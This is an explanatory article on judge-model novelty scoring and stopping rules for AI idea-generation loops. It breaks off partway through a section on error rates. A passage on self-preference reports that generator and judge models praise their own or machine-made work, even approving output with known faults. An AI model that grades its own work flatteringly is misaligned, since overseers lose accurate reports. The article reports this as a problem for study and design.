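# Using a judge model to score the novelty of AI-generated ideas and decide when to stop generating

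## How a judge model controls a generation loop

A judge-controlled generation loop uses two language models, which are programs like ChatGPT or Claude. The generator proposes an idea, and the judge returns a novelty score, a number or verdict that rates how new the idea is. Ordinary code compares the score with a threshold to determine whether the idea passes. A stopping rule then determines whether the generator runs again or the loop ends. Most of the loops that researchers have studied produce ideas for research papers, though people have also built them for recipes and web pages.

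In a hypothetical run, the generator proposes ways for a hospital kitchen to throw away less food. The judge compares each proposal with a list of measures that hospitals already use and scores it from 1 to 10. Whenever a proposal scores below the threshold of 7, the generator receives the judge's comments and rewrites it.

| Round | Proposal | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serve smaller portions | 2 | Fail, rewrite |
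| 2 | Serve smaller portions to patients who left food yesterday | 4 | Fail, rewrite |
| 3 | Set each patient's portion from the weight of the last three returned trays | 6 | Fail, rewrite |
| 4 | Set each portion from the patient's medication times, since some drugs dull the appetite for a few hours | 8 | Pass, stop |

The loop outputs the fourth proposal and its score of 8. The score means only that this judge, with this list, rated the proposal above the threshold. Some hospital may well already do what it proposes.

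*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) gives the general form of a stopping rule by defining the stopping time as τ = min{t : H(s_t) ≠ continue}. The loop ends at the first round t at which the rule H, applied to the measurements s_t, returns anything other than "continue". In the kitchen example, s_t is a single score. In the paper, a writer model and a critic model answer questions from documents, and s_t includes the critic's verdict, a weighted average of four judge scores, and the distance d_t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_{t−1}), where e_t is the embedding of draft t. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts get similar lists, so a d_t near zero means that the draft has barely changed since the previous round. A practical loop also needs a cap on rounds, because a score may never cross the threshold.

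### Stopping on a high score or on a low one

The kitchen run is a revision loop, which rewrites one idea until its score is high enough. SciMON, a system for generating ideas from scientific literature (*Data for SciMON*), compares each idea with earlier papers and revises it until it is novel enough. *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (2026) describes a loop of the same type, which sends the judge's reasons back to the generator until a draft scores at least 4 out of 5, for up to ten rounds.

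A listing loop repeatedly prompts the generator for one new idea, shows it the earlier answers, and stops when an idea fails a check. AidanBench, a benchmark for language models, works this way, and *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) applies the design to scientific questions. The paper's loop stops when an answer scores below 0.15 for novelty or below 15 for coherence. The length of the list can then be used to measure the generator.

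A lenient judge makes a revision loop stop sooner and a listing loop run longer. Suppose a more generous judge adds two points to every score. The kitchen's revision loop now gets scores of 4, 6 and 8 and stops a round early, with the idea about weighing trays, which the stricter judge had rejected. Suppose the kitchen also runs a listing loop, and the stricter judge scores four successive ideas 9, 8, 7 and 5. That loop stops at the fourth idea, with three on the list. Under the more generous judge, the 5 becomes a 7, so the fourth idea passes and the loop keeps collecting ideas it should have rejected. A severe judge has the reverse effects, so a short run can be a good or bad sign depending on the type of loop.

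The harm from a single error also depends on the type of error and the loop. A false pass is when the judge accepts an idea that is not novel, and a false reject is when it rejects one that is. In a revision loop, one false pass ends the run with the wrong answer, whereas a false reject leads to another rewrite. In a listing loop, a false pass adds a repeat to the list and the run continues, but one false reject ends the run when the generator may still be able to produce many novel ideas. A judge tuned for one of these loops may therefore work badly in the other.

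Many systems generate a fixed number of candidates instead of using the judge's score to decide when to stop. They use the judge to rank the candidates and keep the best that the budget allows. *SciDER* (2026), a system for automated research, ranks a pool of seed ideas, keeps the top few, and rewrites and combines them within a fixed number of model calls. Ranking removes the leniency problem because adding two points to every score doesn't change the order. *SciDER* gives a similar reason for having its judge rank ideas, which is that absolute scores drift from run to run.

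Selection always produces a top-ranked idea, even when the whole pool is poor. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed refinement budget on a shared pool of ideas across ten research settings. Reranking the raw ideas without refining them produced none that were both strong by the paper's scoring rubric and free of duplication. Refining every candidate worked, but it was not the best use of the budget. These ratings are proxies because nobody carried out the ideas, but they suggest that a judge cannot get strong ideas from a weak pool just by ranking it.

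### New compared with what

Every novelty score depends on a reference set, the things with which the judge compares an idea. The usual terms come from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who separates psychological creativity (P-creativity) from historical creativity (H-creativity) in *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004). A P-creative idea is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. An H-creative idea is one that, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. Boden's example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the girl's remark is still imaginative. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but the reverse is not true.

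The kind of novelty a loop tests for depends on its reference set. A listing loop that checks each idea against earlier ideas in the same run tests for novelty to the maker, but only in the narrow sense that the idea is new to that run. A revision loop that uses retrieval, searching for related papers and showing them to the judge, tries to test for novelty to the world, but is limited to what the search finds. If the judge has no documents, the reference set is whatever it retains from training, which nobody can inspect. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) treats the reference set as an explicit setting of the evaluation, where a training corpus, a body of human writing and a model's own samples each give a different notion of novelty.

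*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) studies only P-creativity, or novelty to the model itself, for two reasons. The first is practical. Historical novelty is nearly impossible to validate outside a few areas where someone can check the answer, such as open conjectures in mathematics, while novelty to the model requires only a record of its past outputs. The second is that the two kinds of novelty are converging as models absorb more and more of what people have written. This reason is less convincing for anyone building a loop, because a model can learn an idea in training and first produce it years later. The idea is then missing from the record of outputs but present in the literature, and training on more text doesn't close that gap.

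Two scores for the same idea can thus differ without either being wrong, so a score means little unless its reference set is stated. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports a local novelty score, measured against the eight papers that the generator received, and a global novelty score, measured against further papers from a web search.

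### Novelty, quality and diversity

An idea can be new but useless. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the relevant properties separately. Let y be a response, μ(y) its usefulness for the task, and d a measure of how much two responses differ.

- Quality is the expected value of μ(y).
- Novelty is the expected value of min d(y, r) over all r in the reference set, which is the distance to the nearest thing already there.
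- Diversity is the expected value of d(y, y′) for two independent responses to the same prompt.

Novelty is how much an idea differs from the reference set, and diversity is how much the generated ideas differ from each other. A model that always returns the same correct, predictable answer has quality without diversity. A model that varies its output among familiar patterns has diversity without novelty, and incoherent output can be highly novel. Raising some of these properties can also lower others. By varying a model's standing instructions, Chen and colleagues raised its average novelty from 1.00 to 3.34 on a five-point scale and its diversity from 1.92 to 3.43, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. A loop that stops based on novelty alone does not guard against such a fall, so the scientific listing loop also requires a minimum level of coherence.

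Diversity is easier to overlook because scoring ideas individually doesn't measure it. Wang and colleagues had language models generate 45,000 research ideas with and without retrieved papers. Supplying papers reduced diversity among ideas generated from the same set of papers by 5.6% to 17.9%. When ideas from different sets were pooled, four of the five retrieval methods increased diversity by 10.2% to 18.1%. Average novelty scores changed comparatively little, so a builder who tracked only those averages would have missed most of retrieval's effect. Similarly, a loop that checks every idea against published papers, but never against its own earlier output, can return ten ideas that are each novel but are all variants of the same idea.

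### Why people automate the judgement

A generation loop uses a judge model because models produce ideas faster than experts can assess them. *InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a bottleneck at the start of the research process, where specialists are scarce, slow and expensive. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needed 105 computer science researchers and more than 6,000 pairwise comparisons, in which a reader picks the better of two ideas, to rank the output of 14 models and 5 agent designs. A loop cannot wait for an evaluation of that size between rounds. A judge model is faster and less expensive, but *Ideation Arena* also found that current judge models do not reliably reproduce the experts' preferences.

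A stronger argument is that judgement is the main limit on what such systems can achieve. If a model can write a thousand proposals cheaply, it hardly matters that most are bad, as long as something can find the few good ones. Suppose that 5 proposals in 1,000 are worth pursuing, and that the judge accepts 4 of those 5 but also wrongly accepts one in ten of the rest. It returns about 104 proposals, 4 of them good. Generating twice as many proposals doubles both numbers, so the proportion of good ones stays the same. Cutting the wrongful acceptances to one in a hundred leaves about 14 proposals to read, 4 of them still good.

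Boden noticed the same imbalance in programs that evolve pictures. Making the transformations was relatively easy, but it was hard to state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to select the pictures, so a gallery visitor selected them instead. Brown makes the same point about corporate innovation in *The Novelty Problem*, citing an experiment in which one of the researchers, rather than a model, sorted AI-generated research ideas. Sorting the same output by hand raised the overall rating of the selected ideas by only about half a point, from 4.85 to 5.34, and did not change their feasibility.

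Gwern's proposal in *LLM Daydreaming* relies on good ideas being easier to recognize than to invent, which is a reason to expect that models can do this work. His loop draws two random facts from a store, asks a generator for a non-obvious connection, and has a critic model score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results go back into the store for later combinations. Almost all combinations will be worthless, and Gwern guesses that the search could cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use.

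It is doubtful whether that holds for novelty. A judge can assess a pun from the text alone, but to recognise an idea as new it has to know what already exists elsewhere. The value of a research idea is also only weakly observable when someone proposes it, because it depends on experiments that nobody has run (*AI for Auto-Research*, 2026). The diversity score of 1.92 out of 5 for ordinary sampling means that a large pool may hold far fewer distinct ideas than its size suggests, and a judge can only choose from the ideas in the pool. Machine judgement is improving. According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic compared its Claude models' proposals for the next step in real research sessions with what its researchers had chosen, and the model's step came out better in 50% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60% for Claude Mythos. However, choosing a sensible next step is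 a different skill from knowing whether an idea is new.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke tried to build a loop like Gwern's. His *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas* reports that the five models he used, all since superseded, tended to make vague connections. Given fungal networks and touch screens, they might suggest touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium", without explaining what that would look like. Restricting the raw material to concrete mechanisms helped, as did giving the system a specific problem. Collecting random facts also took manual work, because a single prompt kept returning the same small set.

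When the system generated ideas on subjects he did not know, Goedecke often could not tell the good ones from the bad. Once he fixed the problem to something he knew well, the valuable ideas became obvious. His published code, *idea-mill* (sgoedecke), draws six mechanisms by default, has a model score the resulting ideas for relevance and plausibility, and returns the top three. The number of draws is set in advance, and the model does not score novelty. Goedecke judged that himself, reporting a few promising ideas that he had not thought of, which makes them new to him in Boden's terms.

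### Why the generator does not grade itself

Most builders separate the generator from the judge, although one model would be simpler to run, because models tend to overrate their own output. Researchers call this bias self-preference. Prithvi Rajasekaran, whom InfoQ (2026) identifies as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, encountered this problem while building a loop for web page design that used four grading criteria, including originality. In his article for Anthropic, he writes that agents confidently praise their own work even when a human observer finds it plainly mediocre, and that the problem is worst on subjective tasks, where no test can check the result.

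Separating the judge from the generator did not fix this on its own. The judge was still a language model and still rated machine-made work too generously. In early runs on software, it would identify a real fault and then approve the result anyway. Rajasekaran argues for the split because a separate judge is much easier to tune towards scepticism than a generator is. He tuned his by reading its logs, finding verdicts he disagreed with, and rewriting its instructions over several rounds. Others use training to make the judge differ from the generator. The SPARK system of Sanyal, Schapiro and colleagues (2025) pairs its generator with a judge trained on 600,000 scientific reviews.

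The choice of judge may matter more than the number of rounds. *Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026) ran a search loop on recipes for a baking contest and had four models rate the creativity of the finished recipes. Running 5, 15 or 30 rounds gave average ratings of 3.92, 3.84 and 3.93. Swapping the judge inside the loop for a smaller model raised most of the ratings, but not the one for originality. Repeated search raised the loop judge's own score from 4.00 after one round to 4.71, while the creativity rating stayed near 4.1. That judge was applying the contest's rubric, so the mismatch is not surprising. The study is a pilot in which models did all the rating, and the larger of the two in-loop judges was also one of the four final raters. A held-out judge, which checks the loop's output but plays no part in the loop, would have avoided that overlap.

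## Choosing a reference set and computing the novelty score

A builder has to choose what to compare each idea with and how to turn the comparison into a score. These choices are linked by how much computation each comparison takes. Once the embeddings of ten thousand abstracts are stored, comparing an idea with all of them takes only simple arithmetic. A judge model has to process the full text of everything it compares, and many systems give it only about ten papers at a time. Methods that need little computation per comparison can therefore use a large reference set, while those that need more depend on a search to find the right few papers.

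### Distance between embeddings

The checks that need the least compute count shared words instead of calling a model. AutoResearchClaw, an automated research system, flags an idea when its keywords and title overlap enough with those of a known paper. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewrote published papers as new proposals and ran this check on them. The check caught 90 of 100 when the rewriting changed little more than "we did" to "we propose", but none of the 300 that were reworded more heavily.

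Embeddings cope better with rewording because they depend less on the exact words. The listing loop in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* takes a new idea r and the set R of earlier ideas, and computes

E(r, R) = 1 − max cos(e(r), e(r′)), with the maximum taken over every r′ in R.

Here e(r) is the embedding of r, and the cosine is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Suppose the run already holds three ideas, and the new one has similarities of 0.62, 0.71 and 0.88 to them. Only the highest similarity affects the score, which is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. This is below that loop's threshold of 0.15, so the run would end.

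Adding ideas to R can never lower the maximum similarity, so it can never raise the novelty score. If a fourth earlier idea has a similarity of 0.80 to the new one, the score stays at 0.12, but if the similarity is 0.93, the score drops to 0.07. A fixed threshold therefore gets harder to pass as the list grows. This is partly desirable in a listing loop, since a longer list contains more ideas that could be repeated, but scores from round 4 and round 40 are not comparable. Similarly, a score of 0.2 is harder to reach against 2,000 paper abstracts than against 20.

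This method scores a change of subject or phrasing as novelty. In the hospital kitchen, the proposal to set portions from medication times has the same purpose as the proposal to set them from tray weights, and most of the same wording. An embedding may well place the two close together, although the first uses a new mechanism. It would place a routine idea about repainting the canteen further away.

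Liu and colleagues tested how well similarity checks reject disguised papers without also rejecting good ideas, which were machine-generated proposals containing something that researchers later published. They scored each check by the share of disguised papers it rejected minus the share of good ideas it rejected, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. A threshold on the highest cosine similarity scored only 0.21 with a general-purpose embedding model, and 0.33 and 0.45 with models trained on scientific papers. BM25, an old search formula that weights shared words by their rarity, scored 0.57. A likely reason is that a new idea in a busy field is about as close to existing papers as a disguised copy is, while even a thorough disguise keeps some rare technical terms.

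### Similarity scores from a judge

The formula also works when a judge model supplies the similarities:

L(r, R) = 1 − max J(r, r′), again over every r′ in R,

where J(r, r′) is the judge's similarity score for the pair. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* runs this check alongside the embedding check, to catch ideas that share a concept but not a vocabulary. A judge can be told that only the mechanism counts, and an embedding model usually can't.

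Each new idea has to be compared with every earlier one, so the tenth idea needs nine comparisons, the fiftieth needs 49, and a run of 50 ideas needs 1,225 in all. A builder can ask for many comparisons in one call, but the judge then has to read a list that keeps getting longer. The guarantee that the score never rises is also weaker than with embeddings, because it assumes that the judge gives the same pair the same similarity every time. If the judge lowers a pair's similarity from 0.88 to 0.80 when the list gets longer, an idea that failed in one round would pass in a later one.

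When the judge misses a resemblance, this method counts the miss as novelty. Overrating a resemblance is just as serious, because only the highest similarity counts. One inflated similarity among 49 is enough to fail a new idea, and in a listing loop that failure ends the run.

Both formulas score single ideas. To measure how varied a generator's output is, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, use semantic entropy, which other researchers developed for detecting false statements by language models. They sample ten continuations of the same problem and put two into the same cluster if each implies the other. The probability P(C) of a cluster is the sum of the probabilities that the generator assigned to its members, and the entropy is

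H = −Σ P(C) log P(C), summed over all clusters.

If ten equally likely samples all mean the same thing, H is 0. If they fall into clusters of seven, two and one, H is 0.80, and with five clusters of two, it is 1.61. Rephrasing an idea adds nothing to H, because the paraphrases fall in the same cluster.

People compared the breadth of ideas from three models on 50 problems about unusual uses of everyday objects. Semantic entropy agreed with their majority verdicts at a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This was a modest improvement over average cosine similarity, which takes less work to compute and scored 0.49. Semantic entropy also needs the generator's token probabilities, which many model providers no longer reveal. Like any diversity measure, it can be high for ideas that differ from each other but are all textbook answers.

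### Scores on a rubric

A pointwise judge reads one idea and scores it on a scale with described levels, for example from 1 to 5. Scoring an idea takes one call, however long the list is, and the score is easy to compare with a threshold. RINoBench, a benchmark built on conference reviewers' novelty ratings, tests judges on research ideas in roughly this way.

Quality is the main thing a rubric judge mistakes for novelty. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, show this with RAG-Novelty, a judge that scores a paper from 1 to 10 using its title and abstract, the average date of similar papers, and their average similarity to it. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with reviewers' ratings on papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR that the reviewers had agreed were high or low in technical novelty. The other seven systems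 had correlations of 0.18 or lower.

Two further checks weaken this evidence for the rubric judge. When Liu and Zhai replaced each paper's information about similar work with that of a random other paper, the correlation stayed at 0.68. When they kept only papers that the conference had accepted, the correlation vanished. The reviewers had almost always rejected the papers that they agreed were unoriginal, so a judge could match their novelty ratings by recognising a good abstract. A loop that uses such a judge would reward ideas for being well presented.

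Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tried to control for quality by grouping ICLR papers by their soundness and presentation scores, so that accepted and rejected papers would differ mainly in their ideas. A rubric judge then gave the 513 accepted papers an average of 2.84 and the 513 rejected ones 2.85. This suggests that much of rubric judges' apparent skill at recognizing new ideas comes from responding to other qualities. It doesn't prove that they can't recognize new ideas, because acceptance is a crude label for originality and the rubric covered contribution and overall quality without a separate mark for novelty. The judge also gave consistent results across three runs on the same item only 40% of the time, which matters a good deal when a single mark can stop a loop.

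Lu and colleagues also tested perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text's words are to a language model, and an index of word sequences that do not occur on the web. Accepted and rejected papers scored nearly the same on both. Researchers mostly describe new ideas in ordinary technical prose, so neither measure is much use for scoring those ideas.

### Pairwise choices and tournaments

A pairwise judge reads two ideas and picks the more novel one. This avoids having to define what a score of 4 out of 5 means, and it can work well on self-contained problems. Tan and colleagues had a pairwise judge rank 30 solutions to the everyday-object problems, and its ranking correlated at 0.80 with the majority ranking by people.

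Comparing every pair of ideas takes many judge calls, so some systems run a tournament instead. In a Swiss tournament, each round pairs ideas with similar records. With 20 ideas, five rounds take 50 comparisons instead of the 190 needed for all pairs. A tournament only ranks the ideas against each other, so it can be used to choose from a pool but can't by itself determine when to stop generating.

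The question in the prompt matters as much as the format. Chenglei Si and colleagues ranked research ideas in a Swiss tournament, asking the judge which of two proposals a top conference had accepted. Liu and Zhai entered a paper in this kind of tournament with its 19 nearest neighbours, then added another text. For papers on code generation, the original paper's rank fell in 71% of cases when the added text was a copy of it, 68% when it was a paraphrase, and 73% when it was an unrelated paper. The extra competitor lowered the paper's rank, but there was no sign that the judge detected redundancy, which is unsurprising because the prompt asked about conference acceptance.

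Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, turn pairwise choices into an absolute score with the Elo system from chess. An idea with score s_A has an expected result against a paper with score s_B of

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/1.5)),

and after the judge's verdict S_A, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, its score changes by K(S_A − E_A). With K at its starting value of 0.5, beating an equally rated paper adds 0.25, while losing to a paper rated 1.5 points higher costs only about 0.05. The comparisons end when a change is smaller than a set amount.

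This stopping rule would eventually be met even if the judge chose at random, because K shrinks by 5% after each comparison. By the fiftieth, no verdict can change the score by more than about 0.04. The rule might also be met after a single comparison, since a tie with an equally rated paper barely moves the score. LigBench uses the procedure for overall quality, contribution and soundness, but not for novelty, on the grounds that novelty requires a comparison with the existing literature.

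### Judging against retrieved papers

A retrieval-based judge searches for related work and decides whether any of it already contains the idea. In the simplest version, from *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025), the judge receives the titles and abstracts of the ten most relevant papers and returns True if none of them significantly overlaps with the idea. The prompt tells it to be "a harsh critic for novelty", but even a harsh judge can return True for an old idea if the search misses the paper that contains it.

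In The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from idea to written paper, the judge directs the search. According to Liu and colleagues, the judge writes a query, reads up to ten results from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, and either returns a decision or writes another query, for at most ten search rounds. In the notation of the previous section, the judge's search has its own stopping time within each round of the outer loop.

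If the ten rounds pass without a decision, the system counts the idea as not novel and discards it. A rejection can therefore mean either that the judge found the idea in a paper or that it reached no decision. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky et al., 2025) found that this default decided 18 of 32 test ideas. The test gave the judge a fixed set of ten papers, which probably left more ideas undecided because the prompt was designed for further searching. Still, a builder should record undecided cases separately, because returning them to the generator as failures means prompting it to fix an overlap that nobody has found.

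The Chain-of-Ideas agent, which also generates research ideas, has the opposite default. It runs up to three queries, with five results each, and passes an idea if the search returns nothing. This default is riskier in a revision loop because a broken search connection would end the run with a pass.

Shahid and colleagues built the Idea Novelty Checker around the problem of finding the right papers. It works in four steps:

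1. **Retrieve.** A language model turns the idea into keyword queries and likely paper titles. A second search uses the whole idea to look for similar passages inside papers. If the generator started from particular papers, the system adds those and their relatives.
2. **Filter.** An embedding model keeps the 100 papers closest to the idea.
3. **Re-rank.** A language model orders these by how well they match the idea's application domain, purpose, mechanism and evaluation, and keeps the top ten.
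4. **Judge.** Another call reads the idea and the ten papers, along with 15 examples that experts have labelled, and returns a verdict with reasons.

Re-ranking made a surprisingly large difference. The complete system recognised 52 of 58 ideas that were not novel. When the re-ranker looked for general relevance instead of matching the four aspects, the system recognised only 8, although the two versions shared about eight of their ten papers. The one or two missing papers were apparently the ones that mattered. With embedding filtering alone, the system recognised 6, and with keyword search alone, 3. Because none of the 58 ideas were novel, a judge that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore measures how often a poor search lets unoriginal ideas pass, but not how often the system wrongly rejects novel ones. On a separate mixed set of 32 ideas, the system's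 verdicts matched the experts' 81% of the time.

The checker counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them to a new domain. By that standard, weighing returned trays in a prison kitchen is novel if the retrieved papers cover only hospitals. If the checker is used in a revision loop, an old idea could therefore pass after being moved to a new setting.

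Systems also differ in how many matches they require to reject an idea. Si and colleagues use a filter that checks the most similar papers one at a time and rejects an idea if any of them has the same problem and approach. The chance of a wrong rejection grows with each paper checked. If the judge wrongly sees a match in 5% of papers, and the errors are independent, checking ten papers produces a false rejection about 40% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' test, the filter rejected all 380 disguised papers, but it also rejected 96% of the ideas that researchers later published in part. The AI Scientist's judge also rejected every disguised paper, along with 52% of the later-published ideas.

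Liu and colleagues propose comparing claims instead of whole ideas. Their system, ClaimNov, extracts about two or three claims from a proposal and finds similar claims in earlier papers. A judge rates from 1 to 5 how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, and the system rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1. It then averages them with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, starting from the closest match, and subtracts the average from 1 to get the claim's novelty. For example, ratings of 4, 3 and 2 become 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and their weighted average is 0.61, so the novelty is 0.39. Using only the highest rating would give a novelty of 0.25. A stronger model reads all the claims, matches and ratings, and gives the verdict.

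ClaimNov caught 367 of the 380 disguised copies and rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas. When the final judge read the eight nearest abstracts without the claim ratings, it rejected 11.8% of them. However, the same researchers designed both the test and the winning system, and their follow-up suggests that ClaimNov is sometimes too lenient. Human annotators looked at a few machine-generated ideas that a model had matched to existing papers, and agreed that nine had already been done. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of the nine, while the simpler judge rejected seven. Disguised copies are easier to catch than ideas that a generator has independently reinvented, and a loop will mostly produce reinvented ideas.

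### Mixed scores

LigBench scores novelty by combining embedding similarity with a judge's opinion. It retrieves related papers, computes their similarities to the idea, and takes 0.6 times the highest plus 0.4 times the average. An S-shaped curve converts this into a score from 0 to 5:

s_sim = 5 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−12(s − 0.72)))),

where s is the weighted similarity. The final score is 0.7 × s_sim + 0.3 × the judge's own rating.

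Take the similarities from before, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.88, and suppose that the judge rates the idea 4 out of 5.

- The average similarity is 0.737, so s = 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.737 = 0.823.
- The curve turns 0.823 into s_sim = 1.13.
- The final score is 0.7 × 1.13 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.99.

The judge scored the idea highly, but one close paper lowered the result below the midpoint of 2.5. Even a perfect 5 from the judge would have raised it only to 2.29. This protects the loop from a judge that overrates well-presented ideas, but a high judge score also can't make up for similar wording when the idea itself is new.

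Including the average means that adding a barely related paper to the search results can raise an idea's novelty score, which can't happen with the plain maximum. Suppose the search returns a fourth paper with a similarity of 0.30. The average drops to 0.628, s drops to 0.779, and the final score rises from 1.99 to 2.36, although the idea hasn't changed. A loop that uses this formula should therefore use a fixed number of papers and exclude weak matches before averaging.

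In LigBench's own tests, the mixed score correlated at 0.724 with human novelty judgements, compared with 0.698 for similarity alone and 0.651 for the judge alone. The gain over similarity alone is small, and the researchers chose the weights that gave the best correlation, so some of the gain may disappear on other ideas. The midpoint of 0.72 comes from the typical similarities in their collection of machine-learning papers, so a different embedding model or field needs a new midpoint.

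### Whether the score moves the right way

Expert ratings of novelty also reflect quality, as the RAG-Novelty result showed. Liu and Zhai avoid this problem by testing only whether a novelty score moves in the right direction when the reference set changes. They score a paper against earlier papers on the same topic, change that set, and score the paper again. The score should fall when the set contains more of the paper's content or moves later in time, and rise when the set becomes less relevant.

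They ran these tests on ten topics in AI research, with up to 100 papers each. The table gives the share of papers for which the score moved in the right direction, with ties counted as failures. Two of the systems are embedding measures. One uses the distance to the nearest paper, and the other, from *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, uses how crowded the paper's neighbourhood is. NovaScore splits a text into small claims and checks each one against the reference set.

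| Change to the reference set | Nearest distance | Neighbourhood density | NovaScore | AI Scientist's judge | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100% | 99% | 73% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase | 99% | 97% | 49% | 73% | 26% |
| Add a quarter of the claims, spread over several papers | 66% | 53% | 43% | 50% | 24% |
| Swap in papers from a distant field | 100% | 99% | 46% | 89% | 29% |
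| Swap the newest earlier papers for later ones | 42% | 36% | 31% | 40% | 17% |

The embedding measures were best at detecting copies, paraphrases and irrelevant sets, and they cost almost nothing to run. They were less accurate when parts of the idea were scattered across several papers, because no single paper closely resembled the whole idea. RAG-Novelty often failed to detect a word-for-word copy, and its score did not change at all for more than half the papers. No system handled the change to later papers, even when those later papers explicitly cited the paper being scored.

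A more realistic test used 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming earlier work. Adding the named work to the set lowered the nearest-distance score in only 25% of cases and left it unchanged in the rest. The score depends only on the most similar paper, so if that paper has a similarity of 0.88, adding one at 0.80 changes nothing, however relevant a reviewer would find it. The named work was typically the eighth-closest paper, so a score that averaged over the nearest 20 or so would have included it more than half the time. ClaimNov's declining weights are one way to count those papers while giving them less influence than the closest.

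A judge can detect scattered overlap if it is used thoroughly. OpenNovelty checks a paper's main contributions one by one against retrieved work. It identified the planted source for 76% to 78% of papers whose claims Liu and Zhai had spread over several others, and it raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered sets. But it used about half a million tokens per paper, which is a lot for a check that may run in every round.

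These tests set a minimum standard, and a system that passes them all may still be a poor judge. For example, its score can move in the right direction but by far too little to cross a threshold. The language-model systems ran on small models, including GPT-4o mini for the AI Scientist's judge, so their figures probably understate what the same designs can do now. The embedding results depend less on the choice of model, because the ties follow from the formula.

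### Matching the method to the loop

A loop that lists new ideas mainly has to detect its own repeats, so embedding distance is a good first screen, with a judge confirming any idea that fails it before the run stops. In a loop that revises an idea until it passes, a missed paper can make the idea look novel and end the run too early, so the money is better spent on searching the literature.

| Method | Listing loop | Revision loop | Ranking a fixed pool |
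|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | First screen for repeats | Screen for close copies of known papers | Removing duplicates |
| Similarity from a judge | Main test, or second opinion on a failed screen | Comparing a draft with a few retrieved papers | Removing disguised duplicates |
| Semantic entropy | Checking how varied the generator's samples are | Little use | Comparing generators before filling the pool |
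| Rubric score | Minimum for coherence | Minimum for quality, not the only test of novelty | Rough first sort |
| Pairwise choice | Little use, since it sets no pass mark | Choosing between two drafts | Main method |
| Retrieval-based judge | Only if ideas must also be new to the world | Main test | Final check on the top few |
| Mixed score | Possible, after resetting the midpoint for the run's own ideas | Cheaper main test, with a fixed number of papers | Sorting when pairwise choices cost too much |

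## Checking the judge against experts

The tests described so far mostly use published papers or rewritten copies of them. Someone building a loop needs to know how often their own judge, with its final prompt and threshold, is wrong about the ideas their own generator produces. They should measure this in a small study with people who know the field before letting the judge control any part of the loop.

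1. Draw a random sample of the generator's own ideas, including ideas that the judge would reject.
2. Have at least two experts rate each idea's novelty and say whether it counts as novel, working separately and without seeing the judge's scores. They need the same reference set as the judge.
3. Measure how often the experts agree with each other.
4. Let the experts discuss the ideas they disagree on and settle on one label for each.
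5. Run the judge on the same ideas. Compute its rank correlation with the experts' ratings, and its false-pass and false-reject rates at the threshold that the loop will use.

The sample should come from the generator because a judge that is accurate on other material may not be accurate on the generator's ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, built a ranker on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that picked the accepted paper from a pair of conference submissions 71.4% of the time. When the same ranker had to separate the best-reviewed proposals from the worst, without experimental results, it was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six judge models and found that small prompt changes swing their accuracy. It also reports a case where the judge that was steadier on human ideas collapsed on generated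 ones.

Si and colleagues compared human and AI proposals, so they had a language model rewrite all of them in one style to hide their source. Experts could then tell the two kinds apart only half the time. In a generation loop, every idea comes from a machine, so the details to hide from experts are the judge's score, the round number and whether the idea passed. Experts also need time to search for existing work. The reviewers in that study spent an average of 32 minutes per review, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to an existing paper to explain why a proposal was not novel. At that pace, having two experts review each of 60 ideas would take about 64 hours of work.

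### Estimating the error rates

The false-pass rate is the share of non-novel ideas that the judge accepts. The false-reject rate is the share of novel ideas that it turns down. Suppose experts label 60 ideas from the hospital kitchen's generator:

| Experts' label | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not novel | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Novel | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The false-pass rate is 8/40, or 20%, and the false-reject rate is 5/20, or 25%. Both are rough estimates. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a rate p observed on n ideas, with z = 1.96:

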